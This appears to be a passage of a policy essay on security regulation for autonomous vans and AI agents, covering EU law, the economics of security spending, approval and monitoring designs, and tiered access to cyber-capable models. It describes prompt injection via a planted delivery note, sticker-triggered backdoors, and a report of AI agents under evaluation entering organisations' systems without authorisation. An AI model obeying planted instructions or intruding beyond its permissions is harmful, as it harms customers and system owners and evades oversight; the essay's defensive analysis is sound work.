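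Prompt injection of the dispatch agent is the clearest gap. A thief could write a delivery note that makes the agent send somebody else's parcel to the thief's address. Article 15 does not apply, because the agent is not high-risk. Regulation 155 treats the manufacturer's servers as a possible route into the vehicle, so the firm would have to consider the agent if it could change how a van drives, but rerouting a parcel does not change that.

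The Cyber Resilience Act applies to an installed agent, but its wording fits badly. From December 2027 the firm may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the whole industry knows that every current language model can be tricked by some planted instruction. A strict reading would therefore ban all such agents, while a loose one would accept prompt injection as a normal property of language models and require nothing. Under a sensible middle reading, the test would be whether a successful injection can do serious harm, given the product as a whole. That would reward a firm that limits its agent to one order at a time, but the Act does not state this test explicitly.

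Reporting already raises a similar difficulty. If the thief's note works, attackers have arguably exploited a vulnerability in the firm's product, and the firm has 24 hours to send a warning. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The firm could treat narrowing the model's permissions as the fix, since this prevents the harm even if the model still follows the note.

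If the firm runs the agent as a cloud service, the duties no longer apply, and neither do most of these questions. Some responsibility then moves to its customers. National laws implementing the EU's NIS2 Directive require medium-sized and large courier companies to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. But a courier company cannot inspect the delivery firm's model or change what the agent may do, so it can only ask the firm about its security and choose another supplier if the answer is poor.

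Model suppliers can in turn refuse to answer the delivery firm's questions. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Since the dispatch agent is not high-risk, the firm has no right to such an agreement. It has to negotiate to find out what was in the training data or how the developer tested for backdoors, and a firm with 1,000 vans has little leverage over a large AI company.

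The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts consider security requirements that affect safety when deciding whether a product was defective. A cyclist hit by a hijacked van could claim compensation from the firm without proving that it was careless. A customer whose parcel was stolen has a weaker claim, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data. Most such losses would fall under the courier's contract.

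## What security rules cost and whether they slow development

A rule that closed the gap around the dispatch agent would cost the delivery firm money and probably delay some of its releases. Economists can explain fairly well why firms buy too little security when nobody requires it. They have much less evidence on how much security rules slow development, and most of it comes from studies of other kinds of regulation.

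### Why firms buy too little security

A courier company choosing between two dispatch agents can compare prices and try out their scheduling, but cannot see whether either agent would obey an instruction hidden in a delivery note. If the safer agent costs 10% more, many buyers will choose the other, and the firm that invested in security will lose sales. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied its proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, lists two main problems with connected products, their poor security and users' lack of information.

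*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models firms whose clients cannot observe how much they spend on security. In the model, firms try to signal their spending but still spend too little. A regulator can correct this by requiring a minimum level of investment, or by making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients. This theoretical result gives a reason to expect underinvestment but does not measure it in any real market.

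A cyberattack can also harm people outside the firm, such as patients whose ambulance is stuck behind hijacked vans, and the firm may never have to compensate them. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that, because of such outside costs, private firms may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society. The Centre for European Policy, a think tank, welcomed the Cyber Resilience Act partly because it would make manufacturers bear more of the cost of their unsafe products.

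The risk of lawsuits and reputational damage already pushes firms towards more security. The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, asked how strongly product liability law has this effect, because new rules only need to add the security that existing pressures don't produce. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much that is.

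### How much a firm should spend

Gordon and Loeb published the best-known model of security spending in 2002. Let $v$ be the probability of a breach without extra spending, $L$ the loss it would cause, and $s(z,v)$ the probability that remains after the firm spends $z$. The firm chooses $z$ to minimise

$$s(z,v)\,L + z,$$

the expected loss plus the cost of the protection. It should keep spending as long as another pound prevents more than a pound of expected loss.

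Suppose a maker of warehouse robots faces a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it £10 million, so its expected loss is £1,000,000. Spending $z$ pounds reduces this to

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.00001z + 1}.$$

The first £100,000 halves the expected loss, which saves £500,000. The next £100,000 saves about £167,000, and the one after that only £83,000, which is less than it costs. The best amount is therefore between £200,000 and £300,000. To find it exactly, set the saving from the last pound equal to one pound:

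$$\frac{10}{(0.00001z+1)^2} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = 100{,}000\,(\sqrt{10}-1) \approx £216{,}000.$$

Now suppose that a breach costs outsiders as much again. The total expected loss is £2,000,000, the 10 in the equation becomes 20, and the best spend for society is $100{,}000\,(\sqrt{20}-1)$, or about £347,000. The table compares four levels of spending:

| Spending | Firm's expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Spending plus all losses |
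| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| £216,200 (best for the firm) | £316,200 | £316,200 | £848,700 |
| £347,200 (best for society) | £223,600 | £223,600 | £794,400 |
| £600,000 | £142,900 | £142,900 | £885,700 |

A rule that required the firm to spend £347,200 would make it about £38,000 worse off, which is why it would not spend that much voluntarily. Outsiders would gain about £93,000, and society as a whole would gain about £54,000.

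That gain is small, and a badly designed rule could easily wipe it out. Society would be better off without the rule if complying also required £60,000 of paperwork that prevented no breaches, or if the rule demanded more than about £532,000 of spending, even if all of it went on real protection. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the £216,200 that the firm would spend anyway. The case for regulation is much stronger if firms overlook their own risk or if outsiders lose far more than the firm. If outsiders lost nine times as much as the firm, the best level of spending for society would be £900,000.

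Bankruptcy widens the gap too. Suppose the robot maker is a start-up with only £2 million to lose. A £10 million breach costs it at most £2 million, so its expected loss is £200,000 and its best spend on security falls to about £41,000. The risk to everyone else is unchanged. Small firms may therefore have the weakest reason to protect other people, although rules burden them most.

### What the model leaves out

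For two broad classes of $s$, Gordon and Loeb showed that a firm should never spend more than $vL/e$, or about 37% of its expected loss. In the example, that ceiling is about £368,000. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) report in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that mathematicians have since extended the result to many other functions, and that other researchers have found cases where it fails. When a breach also harms outsiders, the ceiling on spending for society is about 37% of everyone's expected loss, which can exceed what the firm stands to lose.

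The model assumes that each extra pound prevents less loss than the one before, and that a firm can spend enough to bring the probability of a breach as close to zero as it likes. Some protections do not fit these assumptions. A partly built system for signing updates protects nothing, and no amount of training has yet made a language model immune to planted instructions. The model also leaves out the attacker's choices. If a firm hardens its server, an intruder may attack a supplier instead.

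Someone also has to supply the numbers for the Gordon-Loeb model. Colorado State University's lecture slides, *Gordon-Loeb Models*, note that it was derived without using any data.

The 0.00001 in the robot maker's example is also an assumption. If a pound bought half as much protection, the firm's best spend would rise from £216,000 to about £247,000, because more of the loss would remain for each further pound to reduce. If a pound bought only a tenth as much, the best spend would be zero. A regulator who misjudged this number could require far too much or far too little spending.

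### The case against security rules

Compliance has fixed costs. If getting a van's security approved cost €500,000 regardless of sales, that would add €5 per van for a manufacturer that sells 100,000 and €500 for one that sells 1,000. The Commission accepts that the Cyber Resilience Act would in principle hit small firms harder, because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over. In its consultation, smaller manufacturers rated broad mandatory rules 4.05 out of 5 for effectiveness, slightly above the 3.85 from manufacturers as a whole, but these ratings did not measure whether they could afford to comply.

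A rule that names a technique can also keep firms using it after it stops working well. If lawmakers had required filters against prompt injection in 2024, firms would still be paying for them, even though adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues have since beaten most such filters. Firms could not then spend that money on something better, such as limiting what the agent may do.

Approval takes time, and that can make products less secure. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each day of exploiting a known flaw, and a fix has to wait 30 days for approval. The chance that somebody exploits the flaw in the meantime is

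$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45.$$

Approval can also delay improvements unrelated to attacks, such as better detection of cyclists, and people may be hurt while they wait. The harm depends on which changes need approval, and a rule that let firms ship urgent fixes before approval would avoid most of it.

Developers can also respond by leaving a market. In ITPro's September 2026 article on the Cyber Resilience Act, the managing director of Wittenstein High Integrity Systems warns that component makers, who often don't know what product their part will end up in, could face "a major hurdle" to selling in Europe. A security officer at Alcatel-Lucent Enterprise, also quoted there, predicts that the Act will give European firms a global advantage. Both claims are forecasts from people with commercial interests.

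### Estimates for the Cyber Resilience Act

The Commission estimated that complying with the Act would cost businesses up to about €29 billion, or about 2% of the market's turnover of up to €1,485 billion. It also estimated that the Act would save €180 to 290 billion a year by reducing security incidents. Even if the whole compliance cost recurred every year, a sixth of the lower savings estimate would cover it.

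The savings are the weak part of this calculation. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), on an earlier draft, called the analysis of costs and benefits incomplete. The Board asked how robust the figures were, particularly those from a single source such as a trade association, and wanted more analysis of the effects on innovation and small firms. It let the proposal go ahead on condition that officials revised the assessment.

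The draft divides the €31.5 billion in costs to businesses into about €13.1 billion for developing products securely, €10.6 billion for testing and conformity assessment, and €7.8 billion for documents and reporting. Roughly 58% of the cost would therefore go to checking and proving security. Some of that spending is useful because testing finds flaws, but it is the part that a better-designed rule could most plausibly reduce.

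Industry estimates are higher but cover more. *The Download* (2024), from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, puts the combined cost of the Act and the NIS2 Directive at €60.2 billion and argues that companies should spend this money on cybersecurity experts and innovation instead. Some of it would go to such experts, since secure development requires them. The figure is based on Commission data and on Frontier Economics' *Assessing the Economic Impact of EU Initiatives on Cybersecurity* (2023), so it is not an independent check on the Commission's estimate.

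Only three in ten companies were prepared for the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2026, according to Bitkom, a German digital industry association. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* reports an Open Source Security Foundation survey in which 66% of respondents knew little or nothing about the Act and 41% of organisations had not worked out whether it applied to them. The survey also found that organisations keep an average of 86 private copies of open-source programs, which they patch themselves at a total labour cost of $258,000 per release cycle. They already pay this without the Act, which may raise the cost by making manufacturers responsible for the components they use, or lower it by persuading them to share repairs with the original projects. Smaller firms are more exposed, since 62% of them rely on open source for more than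 three quarters of their products, compared with 35% of larger organisations.

Nobody can yet check any of these forecasts against results, because most of the Act's duties have not started.

### Cars withdrawn from sale

UN Regulation 155 has been in force for longer, and some carmakers withdrew models because of it. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman in the EU in 2024, when the regulation began to cover all new vehicles, but kept selling them elsewhere. In 2023, Volkswagen ended production of the up!, a small car launched in 2011. Thomas Schäfer, then head of the Volkswagen brand, said the car would have needed a completely new electronic architecture, which would have been too expensive.

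These withdrawals hurt buyers, especially those who wanted a small, cheap car. But they are weak evidence that the regulation slowed development, because all of these cars were old designs nearing replacement. Porsche, for example, was already launching an electric Macan. The regulation may even have moved engineers onto new models sooner. News reports also cover withdrawals but not the models that carmakers adapted without trouble, so a list of discontinued cars does not show what share of models the regulation affected.

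The delivery firm, by contrast, has only one van model, so it would have nothing else to sell if it could not afford to adapt that model.

### Evidence from data protection

The most detailed measurements of how a European technology law affected new products concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

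Because the law applied to any app with European users, the study had no unaffected group of apps for comparison. The figures would also reflect any other changes Google made to its store at about the same time. Some of the apps that left were probably already abandoned, so the fall in new apps is more worrying than the departures.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the American firms, EU firms had 17.6% fewer deals a week and raised 39.6% less money in an average deal. The study covers only the first months, when investors were least certain how authorities would apply the law. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison also counts each such deal twice, as a loss for Europe and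 a gain for America.

Both studies are evidence that a broad law with heavy fines can reduce the number of new products and investment in them. They are only an analogy for security rules, because the GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which many apps relied on for income, whereas a rule requiring signed updates does not change how a van maker earns money. The GDPR also includes a duty to keep data secure, but neither study can separate the effect of that duty from the effects of its other rules.

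Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states that adopted these laws at different times and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that spending before an incident reduced later security failures, but by less when outside pressure had prompted it than when it was voluntary. This fits the worry about paperwork, since an organisation that spends to satisfy an inspector may buy what the inspector checks. Neither study measured whether the rules slowed new products.

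### Whether rules can prompt innovation

Porter and van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can push firms to find improvements they had overlooked. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The modest version is that rules lead to more innovation of some kind, and the bolder version is that this innovation more than covers the cost of complying.

The modest version has reasonable support. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, compared American manufacturing industries over time and found that a 10% rise in the cost of complying with pollution rules went with a rise of about 1.5% in research spending. They found little increase in patents, so the extra research may have gone into compliance or produced nothing new. Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, surveyed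 about 4,200 facilities in seven countries. Facilities under stricter rules tended to do more research, and those that did more research tended to have better business results, but the gain offset only part of the cost of the rules.

The hypothesis might fit security better than pollution because buyers cannot judge security, so a credible mark of approval could let a secure product sell for more. The Commission expects the Cyber Resilience Act to increase sales for this reason, though it gives no figure. Signed updates also make it safer for a firm to add features remotely, and a parts list speeds up repairs. These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether a security rule has triggered them.

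### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the delay was to improve security and alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The security work is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model's parameters.

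Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes other costs. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now also requires tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive training. Smaller research projects continue.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can fall behind its rivals without the whole field slowing much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is a forecast from a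 model of how AI research speeds itself up, and depends on that model's assumptions. The group wants AI development to slow down, so it regards the small number as a disappointment, but the number would reassure somebody worried that security holds back progress.

Anthropic is also the only source for the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is little evidence of how investors judged the delay, because a widely followed index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy its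 shares.

Anthropic chose this delay, so it does not measure the effect of a rule. A company that voluntarily delays alone gives its rivals six weeks to catch up, whereas a rule that bound all of them would leave their order unchanged, except relative to companies in countries without the rule. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

The delay also depends on the kind of rule. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These too are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but the delays are far longer than two or three days because the waiting period would apply to every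 new model and slow the research itself.

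## Ways to set security requirements without slowing development

Two security rules with the same aim can delay a developer by very different amounts. A rule that the delivery firm must keep its signing key on an offline machine delays it once, by a few days, whereas a rule that a regulator must approve every retrained model may delay each release by weeks. Lawmakers have several ways to get strong protection with delays closer to the shorter one. Nobody seems to have compared them directly on autonomous systems, so choosing between them takes a good deal of judgement.

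### Methods and outcomes

A security rule can require a specific method. For example, since April 2024 Britain has banned makers of connected consumer products from giving every unit the same default password. An inspector can check this in minutes, and makers have no good reason to want a shared password. Requiring a specific method works badly when the known methods keep failing, as filters against prompt injection do.

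A rule can instead state an outcome and leave the method to the firm, which is then free to use a newer or cheaper one. The trouble is that serious attacks are too rare to measure. Suppose a regulator permits at most one hijacking per 10,000 van-years. If hijackings happen at a rate $r$ per van-year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ van-years is

$$e^{-rT}.$$

This falls to 5% when $rT$ is about 3, so the firm would need 30,000 van-years without a hijacking to show with 95% confidence that it complies. That would take 30 years with 1,000 vans and 3,000 years with ten.

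Regulators can instead measure how organisations perform in exercises. *The new rules of cybersecurity* (Tyagi and Chandola, 2026) suggests tracking how long an organisation takes to detect an intrusion, contain the affected systems, revoke the intruder's access and restore services. Tyagi used to chair India's securities regulator, which already scores financial firms on an index of 23 weighted parameters. For the delivery firm, an assessor could take over one test van without warning and time the response. The weakness is that firms will rehearse whatever the exercises usually contain.

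Rules could reasonably prescribe methods that are cheap and well established, such as signed updates and separate credentials for each van, and set required outcomes for everything else. Lawmakers would have to judge which methods to prescribe and revise that choice as methods improve.

### Duties that grow, and time to meet them

Lawmakers can also set stricter requirements for some firms than for others. Under India's securities rules, larger firms face periodic assessments that smaller ones do not. This spares small firms some fixed costs and focuses inspectors on the firms where a failure would do the most damage.

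A firm's size is only a rough guide to the damage a breach could cause. Three programmers may maintain a component that runs in a million machines. For autonomous systems, a better measure is how many machines an attacker could take over through a single breach. A firm that ran its 1,000 vans in ten groups, each with its own server and keys, would then face lighter duties than a firm that ran them all from one server, because a single breach would reach only one group.

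Thresholds also distort firms' decisions about size. If a duty costing $50,000 a year begins at the hundredth van, a firm may stop growing or split itself into two companies. Raising the duty in smaller steps weakens this incentive. Regulators can also count all vans that run the same software, whoever owns them.

Phasing in a requirement gives everybody time to comply. Suppose a secure chip costs $60 in a new van design and $900 to fit to an existing van. Applying the rule only to new designs would save a firm with 1,000 old vans $900,000, but those vans would stay vulnerable until the firm retired them. As a compromise, UN Regulation 155 covered new types of vehicle two years before it covered all new vehicles.

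The notice period for a new security requirement should depend on how long the change takes to make. A few weeks is enough to change a login method, but redesigning a braking system takes years. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give vetted defenders fuller access to their models, and both have tightened the entry conditions. OpenAI gave individual members 22 days' notice that they would need hardware security keys. Anthropic allowed 70 days for a move to stronger logins and the end of long-lived access keys.

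Phasing in rules by exempting existing products, as the AI Act does, can discourage security fixes because a fix might end the exemption. Lawmakers could prevent this simply by stating that a security fix never ends an exemption.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a product on a limited scale, under an authority's supervision and on agreed conditions. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but must still compensate anyone it harms.

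A delivery firm could run ten autonomous vans in one district, below 30 km/h, with staff nearby. It would learn what the authority expects before building 1,000 vans, and the authority would learn how such vans fail. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms entering the British financial sandbox later raised about 15% more capital than firms that stayed out. Some of that difference may come from the regulator picking promising applicants.

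A trial without a cyberattack proves very little about security. Ten vans in one district are hardly worth attacking, and an attacker with a good method would save it for the full fleet. The authority should therefore require a competent tester to attack the vans during the trial. Sandboxes also need skilled officials, and if an authority can supervise only five trials a year, the sixth firm has to wait.

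### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it has taken stated precautions. Ohio has had one since 2018, which gives a company sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme followed a recognised framework.

Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, proposed something broader at a Harvard event in April 2026. According to Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, he thinks that holding firms liable for every harmful software error would "kill off software development". Under his proposal, a firm that had done the basics, such as using the current known secure version of an open-source package, would not be liable for a bad outcome. A firm that had not would be. (Knake now works for a venture capital group that invests in cybersecurity.)

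This approach appeals to developers because they can find out in advance what they have to do, and a small firm can explain this to an investor. The computer scientist James Mickens doubted that it would be so easy, because AI changes the threat model: somebody outside a data centre can now trick the software running inside it. A rule would have to define the liabilities and say which hardware and software count as compliant, and no such list exists for prompt injection. Even Knake's example is harder than it sounds, since a firm can only update the packages it knows it has. Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy professor on the same panel, called inventories of code "really important and really hard".

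The size of the reward creates another risk. Take the robot maker from the cost calculation, whose best security spending for society was about £347,000. If it were liable for outsiders' losses as well as its own, its costs would be at least £794,400. With a safe harbour that requires spending $z$, it pays $z$ plus its own expected loss:

$$z + \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.00001z+1}.$$

This stays below £794,400 until $z$ reaches about £663,000. The maker would therefore comply with a list nearly twice as expensive as it should be. Lawmakers would see full compliance and conclude that the list was right. At that level, society would be worse off than if the maker had no liability to outsiders.

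A safe harbour also shifts losses from the firm to the victim. A cyclist hit by a hijacked van could have to bear the cost of their injuries because the firm had updated its software packages. One solution is to protect careful firms from fines and from claims for purely financial losses, while still requiring them or their insurers to pay for injuries. Whether to do this is a question of fairness that can't be settled by arithmetic.

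### Buyers and assessors

Large buyers can set requirements without waiting for a law. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers on some of its contracts to hold a basic certificate called Cyber Essentials. If courier companies required their suppliers to meet the EN 304 223 standard, the requirement would also apply to dispatch agents that run only in the cloud, which the Cyber Resilience Act mostly does not cover.

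Purchasing standards are easy to change and apply only to firms that want the contract. They work only if the buyer has some leverage, and they protect the buyer better than they protect people outside the contract, such as a cyclist sharing the road with a self-driving car. A supplier with 20 customers may also have to answer 20 different questionnaires, so governments and large firms would save time by agreeing on a single one.

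Outside assessors, like those who approve vehicles under UN Regulation 155, reduce the problem of firms judging their own security. But an audit that mainly checks documents can still miss a great deal. Tyagi and Chandola describe how a researcher found weak cryptographic keys that independent audits had missed at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues digital certificates. Attackers could have used the keys to impersonate legitimate websites.

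An assessor should study the system's defences, attack the system in ways chosen with those defences in mind, and report how much time and computing power the attempt used. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether a finding of "no successful attack" followed a month's work or an afternoon's. The main objection is the cost, which is the greatest burden for small fleets.

### Incidents and near misses

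Reporting lets other firms learn of an attack before it reaches them, and it slows development less than approval does because the firm does not have to wait for permission. But it adds work at a bad time. India, for example, requires organisations to report certain incidents within six hours, when the few engineers who could write the report are probably still trying to get the intruder out. A short first notice with a fuller report later is easier to manage.

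A reporting duty that falls only on the victim misses breaches the victim does not notice. In October 2026, India's computer emergency response team reported that AI agents under evaluation had got into Indian organisations' systems without authorisation. The organisations had not noticed, and found out because the AI companies disclosed it. Model developers should therefore have a duty to tell any organisation whose systems their agents have broken into.

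Near misses are more common than incidents, so firms can learn more from them. At the delivery firm, for example, a planted note might cause the agent to try to change an address, only for an ordinary program to block the change. Firms are reluctant to report near misses if doing so can lead to a fine. American aviation addresses this by having pilots report to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

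Reports of cyber near misses differ from other near-miss reports because attackers may learn from them. The firm could send these reports monthly, after fixing the flaws, and leave out the attack wording that worked.

### Why one approval is weak evidence

All these designs depend on someone being able to judge whether a system is secure. Test results for ordinary software stay valid until the software changes, but results for a learned system can be misleading from the start, and retraining can make them out of date within a month.

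Suppose an assessor tries 1,000 planted notes on the dispatch agent and it follows none. If attackers chose their notes at random from the same collection, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% would succeed. But attackers adapt, and two of the defences that Deep and colleagues attacked failed only after 2,470 and 2,770 attempts, so both would have passed a test of 2,000. A published test is weaker still, because developers can train on it. An approval is more reliable if it covers what a hijacked agent can do, since a planted note cannot change permissions that ordinary code enforces.

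Retraining causes a separate problem, because a model's performance can vary with the random seed alone. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine language models to detect made-up answers, using four sizes of training set. They ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, changing only the seed, which affects matters such as the order of the examples. With one combination, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level and several of those did little better than guessing, which the average score did not show.

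If the delivery firm retrained every month with a recipe that fails one time in five, the chance of 12 good models in a row would be

$$0.8^{12} \approx 0.07.$$

Approving the January model would not show how often training fails, and neither would the usual paperwork. Choi and colleagues read the descriptions published with 296 fine-tuned models, and none reported the failure rate.

A regulator could demand evidence that a firm's training recipe is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that the recipe fails at most 5% of the time, the firm would need 59 training runs without a failure, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. To show that it fails at most 1% of the time, the firm would need 299. A firm could afford this for a small text classifier but not for a van's perception model, so it would do better to test every model it intends to release. The experiments measured ordinary accuracy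 on text, and a van model could pass a test of ordinary accuracy while being easier to fool with a sticker than its predecessor.

### Monitoring and agreed limits on updates

Under one-off approval, a firm must apply to the authority again for any significant change. This is simple to enforce, and it suits a braking controller that stays the same for years. But a firm that retrains a model monthly would have to apply 12 times a year or run its vans on an old model while the new one awaits approval.

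Monitoring moves the check to after release. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on medical AI, proposes that regulators ask for continuing proof that a system's errors and risks remain within bounds, and review stable systems less often. The firm can improve its product freely as long as errors and risks stay within those bounds. But monitoring detects harm after it has begun, and some attacks leave no trace beforehand. For example, a van with a backdoor triggered by a sticker would perform normally until someone put up the sticker.

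The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a third option, the predetermined change control plan. According to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a medical device maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan with the original product, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers, stress that the maker must make the changes exactly as the plan describes.

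*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that a retrained version of *Fibresolve*, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the new version could not do worse than the old one for subgroups of patients. The subgroup condition is valuable because a better average can hide a decline in particular cases. For example, an autonomous van's model could improve overall but get worse at spotting cyclists at night.

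The method is still new. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found only a minority of devices authorised in 2024 had a documented plan, though the FDA issued its final guidance a year later. Medical devices rarely face an opponent who studies each update. A plan for a van should therefore require an assessor to mount a new attack, at a stated level of effort, whenever the model's training data or architecture changes substantially.

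EU law leaves room for the same approach. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a change counts as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act only if the original assessment did not foresee it. An agent that picks tools from a documented list stays within its approval. One that updates its own parameters in use may not, unless the maker planned and tested for that. The hardest case is an agent whose behaviour drifts through stored memories or unexpected combinations of tools. The paper argues that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully be sold if its maker cannot trace such drift. The practical advice is for the maker to store regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, and to reassess the agent when its behaviour moves past a set limit.

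The van firm's plan could allow monthly retraining on new recordings, as long as the sensors, roads and speeds stay the same. Each new model would have to match its predecessor on every listed type of scene before a staged release. Replacing the lidar, raising the top speed or letting the agent stop vans would need a new evaluation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction between minor changes, which need targeted tests, and changes to a robot's body, physical powers or exposure to hazards, which need renewed evaluation.

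No plan anticipates every attack, so the firm also needs permission to release an urgent fix at once and justify it afterwards. Some firms will use this route for changes that are not urgent. A regulator can check for such misuse by reviewing a sample of the releases, and it seems a smaller problem than leaving a known vulnerability open for 30 days.

### Small firms, volunteers and borrowed models

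Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes about five employees, which a firm with ten vans cannot afford. India's securities rules provide for shared security centres that serve smaller institutions. Twenty small fleets could share a similar centre, although a breach of it might expose them all.

Volunteers who maintain free software need different treatment, because they have no sales to pay for compliance and their workload is growing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company had disclosed about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. A legal deadline would not give volunteers more time, and some would quit. The duty should fall on the company that puts the component into a product and earns money from it, which can repair its own copy and offer the repair to the original project.

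Most makers of agents build on another company's language model, so each company should be responsible for securing the parts it controls. The model's developer chose the training data and can check it for signs of tampering. A delivery firm that builds an agent on the model decides what the agent may read and do. Choi and colleagues note that a service that fine-tunes models for customers sees all the training runs, while each customer sees only one model, so the service should report how often training fails.

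The AI Act already moves duties in this way. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over its provider's obligations. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines say that, as a rule of thumb, a company becomes a provider only if its modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, which is far more than light fine-tuning uses. A firm that downloads an open-weight model may find nobody willing to answer questions about it, and then has to test the model itself or choose one with a responsive developer.

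### Access to the strongest hacking models

Restrictions on AI models are security rules too, and they can slow the people who protect systems. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and withheld it from everyone else. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools eventually.

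OpenAI began with identity checks, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February. By May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. Vetted defenders met fewer refusals, but the company still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists who write working attacks.

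The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
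| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the outer filter, but the model itself still refuses. Blue can be useful despite its 2.0%, because the test contains only the most dangerous kind of request. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, an engineer who does security research as a hobby, used Blue to find a severe flaw in Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, in two hours. Proving that a flaw is exploitable is a different task from finding it, and that proof saves engineers from chasing false reports.

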